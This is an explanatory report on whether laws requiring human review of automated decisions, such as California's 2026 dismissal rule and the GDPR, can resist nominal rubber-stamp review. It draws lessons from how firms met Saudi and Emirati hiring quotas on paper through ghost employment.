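# Can rules that require a human in the loop survive economic pressure to evade them?

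## What does a human-in-the-loop rule require, and what is paper compliance?

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a legal rule that a person must review, approve or operate an automated system, either before its output takes effect or on request afterwards. Lawmakers have written such rules for facial recognition, automated decisions about individuals and, in 2026, dismissal from a job. Much of the burden falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions, rather than on the one that built it. The deployer has to pay for the person and can save money by keeping them in place without having them do the required work. Whether the rules can withstand that incentive is an open question.

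Dismissals illustrate the problem. In September 2018 an outside lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, a US labour regulator, about a warehouse worker who had complained about losing his job. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* recounts the lawyer's description of software that tracked "Time off Task" and issued warnings for missed productivity targets and unexplained absences. Managers asked workers about the absences daily and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. After several warnings, the lawyer wrote, the system automatically ended the worker's employment. Amazon fired about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at one Baltimore site in roughly a year, around a tenth of the workforce there, according to CBS News. The company denied that an automatic system terminated anyone and said its lawyer had been wrong about the software.

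California enacted Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), employers may not rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and where they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision. A manager who opens the worker's file and talks to the worker before signing a dismissal may leave much the same record as one who glances at the productivity figures behind the software's recommendation and signs ten in a row. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) reads the bill as letting the reviewer work from the same data that produced the software's output, whereas an earlier version, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, called for "an independent investigation".

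### In the loop and on the loop

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the human in the loop as someone "involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm". They deliberately don't require the person to be good at the job, because the laws they surveyed regularly put people into automated processes without ensuring that those people can do what lawmakers want.

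Their definition also includes some people whom other writers would place *on* the loop. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) draw the line more sharply by asking what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without them, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux call the first position a gate, as when software acts only once somebody approves, and the second a switch, as when software acts unless somebody vetoes it within a set time.

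According to the lawyer, Amazon's managers were on the loop, since a warning went out unless one of them stopped it. The California law puts the manager in the loop, at least for dismissals that rest primarily on software. This may be a stronger safeguard, but being in the loop means only that the action requires a person's sign-off, however routine that sign-off has become. A manager who clicks "approve" on every case without thinking is still in the loop.

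Oversight requires more than this. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and intervene in it, and is in a position to do so, in order to reduce its risks substantially. They class this as an on-the-loop role, because a person whose approval the process needs is part of that process and may lack the distance to check it. A well-prepared supervisor who can stop the system could therefore protect people better than someone whose approval it requires. This argument is conceptual rather than empirical, and Baum and Laux also point out that supervising from outside demands sustained vigilance without the engagement that comes from taking part. An inattentive supervisor also leaves even less evidence of the lapse than someone who approves decisions without reading them.

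*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. This requires an overseer with enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. An overseer who lacks either is responsible for preventing harm without having the means to prevent it.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as the "loop". Crootof and colleagues use the example of an elevator. No human has been in the loop since elevator operators left if the task is moving the car up and down, but every passenger is in it if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, the manager who signs a dismissal takes only the last step. Other people chose the productivity target, how to measure it and how many warnings would end a job, and a rule that covers only the signature does not apply to them.

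### Three kinds of rule, and what they are for

Some rules require that a person review or operate the system. Examples include California's corroboration requirement and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

In other rules, the absence of a person is the trigger, the condition that decides whether the law's duties apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing".

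A third approach gives the affected person a right to human review on request. The GDPR also does this for the automated decisions it covers, through a "right to obtain human intervention". Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that no guidance exists on how to judge the quality of that review.

A duty to involve a person means the firm must pay for one in every case the duty covers. A right of review costs the firm money only when somebody asks for a review. A rule that applies only to "solely" automated decisions can give the firm a reason to employ a reviewer who does nothing, because the reviewer's presence may take the firm outside the rule.

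Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles for a human in the loop, and complain that policymakers rarely say which they have in mind. Four purposes matter most here.

The most obvious purpose of having a human in the loop is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. It flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check and, if no answer came, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these findings were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44 percent were wrong. The reviewers probably helped, although the cases they saw may have differed from the rest, but they still let through many false accusations. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every fraud determination, which by itself would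 not guarantee an error rate below 44 percent.

A second purpose is to give the affected person a hearing by someone who can understand their side and give reasons. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, a human's participation by itself shows respect for the person concerned. On the weaker version, which they find more palatable, the human matters because they consider individual circumstances or let the person contest the outcome, and a reviewer who never opens the file does neither.

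It can be fair to hold a reviewer responsible for the final decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Otherwise, the reviewer whose name is on the form becomes what the researchers M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", who takes blame that belongs to the people who designed, bought or deployed the system.

Finally, some advocates want to preserve jobs. Crootof and colleagues call this the "warm body" role, which a person can fill just by being present. They cite the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who argues for keeping people in work partly because their wages support consumption and partly because meaningful work matters to self-worth and to the governance of communities. A reviewer with nothing to do still earns a wage, so a sham post supports consumption without providing meaningful work.

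A nominal reviewer can thus preserve a job without catching errors, hearing anyone out or being accountable for anything they control. It would help to know which of these purposes a given law is meant to serve. Crootof and colleagues warn that professions often present protecting their own jobs as a way of correcting errors. According to the California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), the California law's purpose is to prevent abuses, which a nominal reviewer would plainly fail to do.

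### Paper compliance and nominal review

*Paper compliance* is meeting the recorded terms of a rule without serving its purpose. *Nominal review* is a recorded human approval given without independent judgement. Paper compliance with a human-in-the-loop requirement usually takes the form of nominal review, but the two are separate ideas. If a law existed purely to keep people employed, a nominal reviewer would meet both its terms and its purpose.

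A review is nominal when the reviewer approves the software's output without reading the case, even if the output is correct. A reviewer who examines a case carefully may still conclude that the software was right, so agreement alone does not make a review nominal. A signature is poor evidence of whether the reviewer examined the case.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term *quasi-automation* for an arrangement in which the human serves as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise completely automated system. One example is the border police officer who searches passengers on an algorithm's suggestion. Officers are free in theory to ignore a suggestion, but Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that they do. If Wagner is right, the algorithm has in effect made the decision, while the officer remains liable for it. Another example is the outsourced Facebook moderator,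 who typically has a few seconds to review each piece of content.

Wagner offers seven signs of quasi-automation:

- The reviewer has little time for the task.
- The reviewer has few qualifications for it.
- The reviewer bears heavy personal liability if things go wrong.
- The employer gives little support, psychological or otherwise.
- The reviewer must adapt to the system, when the system should serve the reviewer.
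- The reviewer cannot see all the relevant information.
- The reviewer lacks the authority to change the decision, or hardly ever uses it.

These signs are matters of degree, and Wagner sets no thresholds. The last is the hardest to interpret, because a person checking a very accurate system should seldom disagree with it. Still, with the list, an outsider who suspects rubber-stamping could ask about specific things.

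Legal protections written for full automation may lapse once a human is added at the end of the process, even one who changes nothing. European data protection authorities anticipated this, and their joint working party advised, in a passage that Wagner quotes, that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

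In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) define this newer term, by analogy with greenwashing, as the use of language about human involvement to show a system in the best possible light without disclosing its possible downsides. A vendor who advertises a "human in the loop" and never mentions what the human can see or change is humanwashing, whether or not any law applies. The evidence does not support the assurance that "human in the loop" offers. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of humans and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. They also draw on Green (2022), who argued that human oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm. They suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and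 whether anybody has evidence of it.

A firm may install a reviewer to escape a restriction, and allow so little time per case that nobody could do the work properly. But review can also decay without anyone intending it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe how this might happen. A system gives satisfactory answers month after month, and its users come to rely on it more than its reliability warrants, while serious failures are too rare to correct them. Meanwhile, the organisation keeps its nominal oversight but loses the capacity to scrutinise the machine's recommendations. The paper offers this as a perspective and does not estimate how common it is. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, adds to this over-reliance. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) traces some failures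 to technical design choices that are often outside the reviewer's control, and warns against making the reviewer a scapegoat.

The distinction matters for enforcement because the threat of a fine may deter a firm that is deciding whether to cheat, but does much less to deter one that sincerely believes its reviewers are reviewing. In practice, some firms fall between the two. A manager may notice that approvals now take four seconds and decide not to ask why, which saves the firm as much money as ordering reviewers to rush.

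Human-in-the-loop rules are new, so there is little evidence of how firms respond to them. Hiring quotas in the Gulf states have a longer record. Saudi Arabia's Nitaqat system, begun in 2011, grades private firms by their share of Saudi employees, and the United Arab Emirates' policy of Emiratisation requires private firms to employ a set share of citizens. Like human-in-the-loop rules, these policies require firms to use people who cost more than the alternative, which is usually a foreign worker in the Gulf and software running alone under a human-in-the-loop rule. Some Gulf firms registered citizens as employees to meet a quota or collect a subsidy but gave them no real work, a practice called *nominal hiring* or ghost employment.

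## What did Gulf hiring quotas achieve, and at what cost?

In the six Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait, Qatar, Oman and Bahrain), citizens tend to work for the state or the oil industry, and foreigners on temporary visas fill most jobs in other private firms. According to *Can Hiring Quotas Work?* (Peck 2017), foreigners made up 90 percent of the Saudi private workforce outside oil in 2011, the year Nitaqat began.

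Lopesciolo, Muhaj and Pan (2021), in *The Quest for Increased Saudization*, a working paper from Harvard's Growth Lab, trace this split to the oil boom of the 1970s. Saudi GDP rose from $5.3 billion in 1970 to $164.5 billion in 1980, but only about 15 percent of Saudi men and 2 percent of women could read at the start of the decade. The government let businesses bring in migrants on a large scale, and it shared out the oil money by giving citizens well-paid public jobs. In 2014 these jobs still paid roughly 50 percent more than private ones, so young Saudis had good reason to hold out for one. But the population was growing faster than oil revenue, and by 2011 unemployment among Saudis aged 20 to 25 was 40 percent, according to official figures.

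Private employers also had good reason to prefer foreigners. In 2011 the median Saudi in the private sector earned 3.3 times as much as the median immigrant, according to *Labor Market Nationalization Policies and Exporting Firm Outcomes* (Cortés, Kasoolu and Pan, 2021). Part of that gap exists because the two groups do different jobs. Controlling for detailed occupation shrinks the gap to 89 percent, which probably means that a Saudi earned nearly twice as much as an immigrant in the same occupation.

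In *The Costs of Using Quotas to Nationalize the Labor Force*, a popular summary of the same research, Cortés writes that the average foreign worker earned 11 percent of what a Saudi earned in the same occupation. That would make the gap within occupations about ninefold, much wider than the overall gap, but the working paper reports that it is narrower. The 11 percent probably comes from treating the working paper's 89 percent as the amount by which foreigners' pay fell short. The working paper's figure is the one to use.

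Hiring Saudis brought firms other difficulties besides higher wages. Foreign workers had weaker employment protection, and before Nitaqat they could not move to another firm without their employer's permission. Saudi law required firms that hired women to give them separate workspaces and entrances. Many managers had never recruited a Saudi, and Peck found that 74 percent of firms employed none when the programme started.

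### From targets to sanctions

Saudi Arabia had officially demanded much more than this for decades. A 1969 law required Saudis to make up at least 75 percent of a firm's workforce and receive at least 51 percent of its wages. In the mid-1990s the government asked firms to raise their Saudi share by five percentage points a year until they reached 50 percent, and in 2006 it replaced this with a flat 30 percent for the whole private sector. It enforced none of these targets vigorously. Attempts to reserve whole trades, such as taxis and gold shops, for Saudis tended to collapse when prices rose and the public complained. In mid-2011 Saudis held under 10 percent of private-sector jobs.

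The Arab Spring made youth unemployment politically urgent, and in 2011 the Saudi Ministry of Labor replaced the flat target with Nitaqat, Arabic for "bands". Most of the new quotas were far lower than the old target, but the ministry enforced them.

Each firm's quota depended on its industry and size. The ministry started with 41 industries and five size classes, and exempted firms with fewer than ten employees. Within each combination it graded firms red, yellow, green or platinum by their share of Saudi staff. The boundary between yellow and green was the quota that mattered most. Two examples, one from Peck and one from Cortés and colleagues, show how much it varied between firms of 50 to 499 employees:

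| Band | Saudi share, construction | Saudi share, wholesale and retail | Access to foreign workers by the end of February 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0–2% | 0–4% | No new visas, no renewals |
| Yellow | 2–6% | 5–16% | No renewals; one new visa for every two workers who left the country |
| Green | 6–28% | 17–33% | Normal applications; could hire from red and yellow firms |
| Platinum | 28% and over | 34% and over | Unrestricted approval of new visas; could hire from red and yellow firms |

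The sanctions worked through visas because nearly every firm depended on them. From September 2011, red and yellow firms could renew a foreign worker's visa for no more than three months, and red firms could not open new branches. Renewals stopped for red firms in November and for yellow firms the following February. From those dates, their foreign staff could also leave for a green or platinum firm without permission. A construction company that stayed red would therefore lose its workforce as the visas ran out. The ministry said it had designed the sanctions to make staying in the red band prohibitively difficult.

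Firms could not simply report a better number either. The ministry updated its figures weekly, counting foreign staff from visa records and Saudi staff from the social insurance rolls. It graded firms on a 13-week moving average so that a burst of temporary hiring would not help much, and sanctions were automatic. Nitaqat is therefore a useful test of what a state can achieve when it orders firms to use more expensive workers and monitors them closely. However, the ministry monitored registration. Some of the jobs in the figures below were nominal, and none of the studies could reliably separate them from real ones.

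The ministry meant to set the quotas so that slightly less than half of firms would already be green or platinum, but in Peck's data about 84 percent of the covered firms started out red or yellow. In some categories, such as small construction companies, most firms employed no Saudis, so the ministry had no sensible midpoint at which to set the quota.

### What firms did

Peck had the ministry's records for 116,873 covered firms from July 2011 to October 2012. It was hard to separate the effect of the quotas from everything else happening to Saudi firms, so her main method relies on a kink in the incentive to hire.

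Suppose the quota is 10 percent. A firm with 8 percent Saudi staff must raise that share by two percentage points, and a firm with 7 percent must raise it by three, while firms with 11 or 12 percent don't have to raise it at all. The pressure on a firm therefore increases steadily with its distance below the quota and is flat above it. If the relationship between a firm's starting share and its hiring or risk of closure also changes slope at the quota, and nothing else about the firms does, the quota is probably the cause. Firms could not have adjusted their shares to the cutoffs in advance, because the ministry did not publish them until the programme began.

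The quotas increased hiring of Saudis. Near the cutoff, firms hired about 0.24 Saudis for each one they needed to meet the quota. Closures also increased, although the estimated size of this effect varies greatly with the statistical specification. The effect on closures disappears among firms that already had at least one Saudi employee, which suggests that hiring the first Saudi was the main expense.

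The kink only reveals what happened to firms close to the quota. For national totals, Peck turned to a rougher method, difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over the same period. She set red and yellow firms against green firms just above the quota in the same industry and size class. Her estimates for the 16 months are:

- Nitaqat added about 63,000 Saudi jobs at existing firms, out of roughly 169,000 that those firms added in total.
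- It caused about 11,000 firms to close, raising the exit rate from 19 to 28 percent.
- It left total employment at existing firms about 948,000 lower than it would otherwise have been.

Secondary accounts give different versions of the last figure. Cortés, for example, writes of "close to 900,000 fewer workers". Peck estimates that firms that existed at the start had 948,000 fewer workers than they would have had without the quotas. The difference shrinks to 846,000 when she includes firms that entered later, because they employed more people than she would otherwise have expected. Actual employment at covered firms grew by about 753,000 over the period, and Peck estimates that it would have grown by about 1.6 million without Nitaqat.

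The job gains are much less certain than the losses. The 90 percent confidence interval around the 63,000 Saudi jobs runs from a loss of 57,000 to a gain of 184,000, so the estimate is compatible with no gain. The intervals for the losses are 9,000 to 12,000 closures and about 693,000 to 1.2 million fewer workers in total employment. The kink results are better evidence that the quotas raised Saudi hiring, but they don't measure the national increase.

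The estimate of jobs created also depends on how it accounts for green firms, which had already met the quota. Peck's comparison of sanctioned firms with all green firms gave an estimate of 258,000 Saudi jobs, close to the 250,000 that the ministry claimed for the first year. But green firms with more Saudis than the quota required were losing them, in some cases probably to firms that suddenly needed them. Such moves helped red firms comply without adding to Saudi employment. Allowing for this reduced the estimate to 63,000.

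Some firms counted as closed may instead have dropped out of the records by merging, registering again under another name, or shrinking below ten employees. Peck looked for a cluster of firms just under the ten-employee line and didn't find one. However, Lopesciolo and colleagues, using data to 2017, found signs that small and medium firms were staying small to get a lower quota. Peck also attributes part of the damage to haste. Full sanctions took effect within 25 weeks for red firms and 38 for yellow ones, and a slower start would probably have closed fewer businesses.

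Cortés and colleagues studied Saudi exporters. Only about 1 percent of Saudi firms export, but these firms tend to be more productive, and customs records allowed the researchers to measure their sales as well as their employment. Between July 2011 and July 2012, exporters below the quota raised their number of Saudi employees by about 35 percent relative to exporters above it, and cut their foreign staff by 14 to 15 percent. Their total workforce shrank, but their wage bill rose by around 9 percent. They were 1.5 percentage points more likely to go out of business and 7 points more likely to stop exporting. Those that kept exporting sold about 14 percent less.

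The average wage of Saudis at these firms fell by about 4 percent because the new recruits were mostly low-paid and had no more than a high-school education. Close to 60 percent of the exporters that started below the quota reached it within a year, so the policy did well on compliance. The losses remained three years later, so it is hard to dismiss them as a temporary effect of adjusting.

The sample of 1,255 exporters was too small for Peck's kink method, so the analysis compares firms below the quota with firms above it, which exported considerably more from the start. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2011, which supports the comparison. But the fall in export value shrinks and loses statistical significance when platinum firms are excluded, while the changes in staffing are more robust.

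### How a floor became a ceiling

Nitaqat set a minimum share of Saudi staff. Firms below the minimum raised their share towards it, while firms well above it cut theirs. Lopesciolo and colleagues found that the median firm with less than 10 percent Saudi staff raised its share by 3.5 percentage points within a year, and the median firm with more than 20 percent cut its share by 8.4 points.

The downward shift at high-share firms appeared only in the year the quotas took effect. Between 2010 and 2011, the changes at these firms had been symmetric around zero. This suggests that the shift was not just the return to a more ordinary share that often follows an unusually high one.

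For green and platinum firms, the policy made Saudis more expensive and foreigners easier to hire. Red and yellow firms were competing for Saudis, and median pay for those with private-sector experience rose by 22 to 30 percent in a year, depending on education. A medium-sized retailer with 30 percent Saudi staff and a 17 percent quota could cut its Saudi share by 13 percentage points and still be green.

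Fast new visas for workers from abroad seem to explain more than the right of green firms to recruit foreign staff from sanctioned ones, which Lopesciolo and colleagues emphasize. Cortés and colleagues found that fewer than 2 percent of foreign workers changed firms between 2011 and 2012, and that only 28 percent of those who did went from a firm below the quota to one above it.

As a result, Saudis moved towards worse jobs. Their share rose in construction, farming, retail and manufacturing, where they had been scarce and pay was low. It fell in finance and business services, mining and oil, and utilities. By 2014 and 2015, firms were converging on the lowest part of the green band from above and below.

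A human-in-the-loop rule could have the same effect. If a law sets a minimum amount of review, a firm that already reviews its decisions more thoroughly than required may conclude that it can safely do less.

### Did the quotas work?

Gulf hiring quotas arguably brought more citizens into private firms. In Saudi Arabia, the number of citizens working in private firms grew by 233 percent between June 2011 and April 2017, while the number of foreigners grew by 58 percent. The Saudi share of the private workforce rose from 9.6 to 18.2 percent, and most of that increase came in the first year or so of sanctions against firms that missed their quotas.

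The case that the quotas worked is strongest for women. Before 2011, more Saudi women were looking for work each year, but few were finding it. The share of working-age women with a job then rose from 9 percent in 2011 to 14 percent in 2017. At exporters below the quota, women's share of Saudi employees more than doubled. A commentary from KFCRIS, a research centre in Riyadh, reports that firms under binding quotas hired more women each month after the announcement, and that the gap between them and green firms kept widening. It concludes that Nitaqat fundamentally changed women's employment. The labour ministry took part in the research behind the commentary, but the finding is consistent with work by Miller, Peck and Seflek, who argue that the need to hire Saudis pushed firms to pay the one-off costs of starting to employ women. A firm that has already paid for a separate entrance, for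 example, has less reason to go back to hiring only men.

Lopesciolo and colleagues accept the gains but conclude that the costs "far outweighed the benefits over time". They cite the closures, the lost exports and the shift of Saudis into low-productivity industries. They also note that men's employment was already rising before Nitaqat and mostly followed the same trend afterward. Saudi unemployment, which the policy was supposed to reduce, was 12.4 percent in 2011 and 12.8 percent in 2017.

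Their more basic objection is that Saudis and foreigners are not close substitutes. Between January 2017 and June 2019, as the government raised its charges on foreign workers and tightened the quotas during an economic slowdown, about 2.2 million foreigners left the social insurance rolls, but Saudi employment barely changed. Most of those who left were on the lowest wages, in jobs few Saudis would have taken.

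This verdict rests largely on trends, many of which were also affected by falling oil prices, so the evidence does not support wording as strong as "far outweighed". The verdict also depends on whether a fall in foreign employment counts as a loss. Peck's figures imply roughly nine fewer foreign workers for each extra Saudi. An economist would normally treat that as a loss, but Gulf governments have regarded their dependence on foreign labour as a problem in itself. Even so, the studies agree that close monitoring and severe sanctions quickly got firms to register more citizens, at a high cost to the firms.

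### The quotas in 2026

Gulf governments have kept using hiring quotas. In January 2026 the Saudi ministry announced that the previous three-year phase of Nitaqat had helped to employ more than 550,000 Saudis, against a target of 340,000, according to Arab News' *Nitaqat Al-Mutawar Program employs 550,000 Saudis in first phase, ministry says* (2026). The ministry is aiming for another 340,000 over the next three years. The announcement includes no estimate of how many of those 550,000 would have found private jobs anyway, a group that made up the majority in Peck's study.

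New Saudi hiring quotas took effect on 26 April. Vialto Partners' *Next phase of Developed Nitaqat Programme* (2026) describes higher quotas in most sectors and real-time enforcement through Qiwa, the labour ministry's online platform. *Saudi Arabia's Nitaqat 2026 Update*, by Interesse, reports that the programme no longer has a yellow compliance band, so a firm that falls below green is now rated red. The government will also raise the salary at which a Saudi employee counts in full towards the quota.

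More and more, the ministry sets quotas for particular occupations on top of those for whole firms. Semafor's *Gulf countries push nationals to take private sector jobs* (2026) reports that in April it added 69 job types, including data entry, secretarial work and translation, to the list reserved for Saudis. Several partial quotas follow in 2027:

- Project management roles will need to be 70 percent Saudi from 14 February, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia to impose 70% localization on project management roles* (2026).
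- Firms with five or more workers in a group of 94 engineering-technician jobs will need 35 percent from 9 May, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *Localisation of 35% of 94 technical engineering professions* (2026), a report in the Saudi business press.
- The quota for 17 financial professions will be 50 percent, as Diaaeddine (2026), in *Saudi Arabia mandates 50% localization in 17 financial professions*, reports. Al-Eqtisadiah gives the starting date as 23 May and says that it will cover any firm with two or more such employees.

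Saudi unemployment had fallen to 7 percent by the end of 2024, which Semafor presents as a sign that the Nitaqat quota programme works. The quotas may have contributed, but unemployment hardly changed during the programme's first six years, so other changes probably contributed too.

All six Gulf states now have some form of quota, but they combine it with different policies. Oman has long reserved lists of occupations for its citizens. Kuwait sets quotas by sector and tops up the pay of citizens who take private jobs. Bahrain charges employers a monthly fee for each foreign worker, which directly narrows the cost gap between foreigners and citizens, and spends part of the money on training Bahrainis. Qatar has so few citizens that foreigners hold almost 95 percent of all jobs, and until recently its efforts focused on energy and state-linked companies.

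The UAE combines quotas with generous payments to citizens. The government has extended its Nafis programme, which supports Emiratis in private-sector jobs, from 2026 to 2040. Ahmed's *MoHRE warns UAE firms ahead of Emiratisation deadline* reports that firms with 50 or more staff had to raise their Emirati hiring by 1 percent by 30 June 2026 or pay a monthly fine for each unfilled position. They face another deadline on 31 December. By July, more than 190,000 Emiratis were working for some 32,000 private firms, and Ata's *Record milestone* reports compliance above 95 percent.

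The UAE has also begun to specify which jobs citizens should hold. *UAE mandates more Emiratis in healthcare roles* (Ahmed) describes a rule that private healthcare providers must meet half of their Emirati hiring target with specialised staff, such as doctors and nurses, so a hospital can no longer meet the whole target with administrative staff.

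## How did Gulf firms meet the quotas on paper, and how did governments respond?

Nitaqat's automatic checks used official registers, which showed a citizen's name and salary but not whether the person did any work. *Arab Gulf States* (Hertog 2014), a review of hiring policy across the region, describes companies that put Saudis on the payroll at low wages and told them to stay at home. The companies avoided sanctions, and the Saudis received a small income and appeared in official statistics as private-sector employees.

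Hertog could not say how often this happened, but interviews suggested it was especially common in construction. The number of Saudis employed in the industry rose from about 150,000 before Nitaqat to about 300,000 in late 2012, the largest increase of any sector. Construction firms work mainly for the government and could include the wages of idle staff in later bids, so the state may have paid part of the cost of evading its own rule.

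Private firms also found it hard to comply honestly at short notice, because few unemployed Saudis had the skills they wanted. A manager who needed one more Saudi employee within weeks and couldn't find a suitable one still had to register somebody.

### Forms of nominal hiring

The UAE's Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation (MoHRE) calls the practice "fake Emiratisation". MoHRE (2025) defines it as nominal employment, in which a company obtains work permits for citizens and registers them as employees for a purpose other than the one on the permit. The company and the citizen typically sign a contract that has "all the formal elements" but no real employment relationship behind it. *UAE cracks down on fake Emiratisation* (Khalil, 2026) reports a shorter version of the ministry's test, which requires a real wage, real work and subordination, meaning that the employer actually directs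 the employee. Employing a citizen who draws a full salary but never comes in would fail this test.

Al Nassi (2024), writing in *Fake Emiratisation* as the ministry official responsible for inspection, mentions that besides meeting quotas, some firms want government money for employing or training citizens. A firm might register the owner's relatives, who have no intention of working there. It might also dismiss existing staff and rehire them to collect a benefit meant for new recruits, even though the work itself may be real. Firms that meet their targets can also join the ministry's Emiratisation Partners Club. Ata reports that members get up to 80 percent off ministry fees and priority in government procurement, so an undetected nominal employee could help a firm win public contracts.

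Brokers handle some of the trade. *Fake-Emiratisation brokers tempt jobseekers with a "job on paper"* (Al Hammadi, 2026), an Arabic-language report from the emirate of Fujairah, describes brokers who approach unemployed citizens, especially women, and offer to register them with private companies. The broker takes AED 3,500 (about $950) in commission for each person placed, and the contract states a monthly salary of AED 6,000.

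Saudi Arabia's Nitaqat programme at first gave firms extra credit for employing a Saudi woman. According to Hertog, this seems to have led to particularly widespread ghost employment of women. The government dropped the bonus. Hertog also cites a report that 9,000 unemployed Bahrainis were making a living by registering fake companies to trade informally in foreign labour.

Firms could also create jobs that were real but served mainly to fill the quota. For *Labour market localisation policies and Organizational Responses*, Basahal, Forde and MacKenzie (2021) interviewed nine policymakers and 44 people at six Saudi companies in 2013 and 2014. One company, a pharmacy chain, raised the Saudi share of its workforce from 4 to 30 percent in three years. It invented the post of beauty consultant and recruited trained Saudis from its competitors to fill it. A glass manufacturer hired Saudi women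 almost exclusively for low-level jobs such as packing and reserved the higher posts for foreigners. It kept recruiting women to replace those who left, which its recruitment officer compared to refilling a cracked water tank every day.

These employees worked, so an inspector would have no grounds to call their jobs fake. But policymakers had hoped that Nitaqat would lead firms to train and promote Saudis, and packing jobs with high turnover do little to further that aim. Nominal hiring is the extreme end of a range, and any count of it depends on how much work an employee must do for the job to be considered real.

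### The cluster of salaries at SAR 3,000

The statistical evidence from Saudi Arabia is indirect. In 2012 the government decided that a Saudi had to earn at least SAR 1,500 a month to count towards the employer's quota. From 2013 a Saudi had to earn at least SAR 3,000 ($800) a month to count in full.

Recorded salaries then clustered just above the new threshold. Abou Daher (2020), in *Concentration of Saudi Employees within the Nitaqat Minimum Wage*, used social insurance records to follow Saudi employees from 2009 to 2018. In 2018, 52 percent of Saudis in private-sector jobs had a recorded salary between SAR 3,000 and SAR 3,500. The share was 43 percent among men and 70 percent among women.

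By comparison, Abou Daher notes that 2.1 percent of hourly paid workers in the United States earned the federal minimum wage or less that year, and 3.5 percent of workers in Spain earned the Spanish minimum or less. This exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the Saudi figure covers a SAR 500 range and many American states have minimum wages well above the federal one. Even so, it is unusual for half of a country's citizens working in the private sector to earn almost the same amount.

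The timing suggests that the rule caused the cluster. Before 2013 most Saudis in private firms earned less than SAR 3,000 on paper, and afterwards almost nobody did. Of those below the threshold in 2012, 63 percent moved into the SAR 3,000 to 3,500 band in 2013.

Abou Daher considers three explanations. One is that many of the jobs may be real but badly paid. Of the people in the band, 36 percent were 25 or younger, 88 percent had no more than a high-school education and 57 percent had at most two years of experience, so employers would probably have paid them close to the minimum anyway.

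Another possibility is that firms under-reported pay. Social insurance contributions depend on the recorded salary, so a company could pay a salesman who really worked there SAR 5,000, register him at SAR 3,000 and avoid contributions on the difference.

The remaining explanation is ghost employment, in which a firm registers someone only to meet the quota. Such a firm has no reason to record a salary above the minimum that earns full credit.

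All three leave the same entry in the social insurance records, with a Saudi's name, an employer and a salary of about SAR 3,000. Abou Daher therefore looked at how long people stayed and whether their pay rose. Among Saudis who took private-sector jobs in this salary band between 2013 and 2015, 21 percent of men and 27 percent of women left the private sector within a year. Another 18 percent of men and 17 percent of women left in their second year. This pattern could arise because firms used ghost employees as a stopgap while they looked for real recruits, or because the jobs were dull and poorly paid.

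Of those who stayed for two years or more, 58 percent of men and 72 percent of women had stagnant salaries. Employers have no reason to give raises to people who never come to work, but many shop assistants who do come to work also go without raises, so stagnant pay alone doesn't show that a job was fake.

The distribution across firms is also suggestive. At firms with fewer than 50 employees, roughly three-quarters or more of Saudi staff were in the band. Small firms struggle to find useful work for an extra employee, which could lead them to hire ghosts, but they also tend to pay less and may find it easier to misstate wages. In 2018, construction companies employed 23 percent of the women in the band. That share is surprisingly high and fits what Hertog heard in interviews, although these companies also need office staff.

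Telling these explanations apart would require evidence from outside the register. Bank transfers could reveal under-reported pay, and attendance records or workplace visits could reveal absent employees. Without that evidence, the 52 percent should not be read as a rate of ghost employment. The actual rate could even be higher, because a ghost employee registered at SAR 5,000 would fall outside the band.

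### What the Emirati case counts measure

Evidence from the UAE is more direct because its ministry looks for people employed only on paper and announces how many it finds. Gulf News reports the total for about the first 20 months of enforcement. Al Amir's *UAE cracks down on 377 fake Emiratisation cases* gives the latest half-yearly figures, and Khaleej Times' *UAE: Over 400 fake Emiratisation cases found in private sector* (2025) gives the number of Emiratis in private jobs in mid-2025.

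| Period | Cases detected | Firms involved | Emiratis in private jobs at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 to 14 March 2024 | 1,963 | 1,202 | not given |
| First half of 2025 | 405 | not given | about 152,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 377 | 266 | more than 190,000 |

The 405 cases in the first half of 2025 equal about 0.27 percent of the Emiratis then in private employment. The share for the first half of 2026 is about 0.2 percent. The ministry says the practice is limited and not a concerning phenomenon in the labour market.

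These percentages don't support that conclusion, because they count only the cases inspectors found. If inspectors catch one nominal employee in ten, the 405 cases imply about 4,000, or 2.7 percent of Emiratis in private-sector jobs. If they catch one in fifty, the share is above 13 percent. None of the announcements includes an estimate of how many cases go undetected. The percentages also compare cases found over six months with everyone employed at the end of that period, including people hired long before the quotas.

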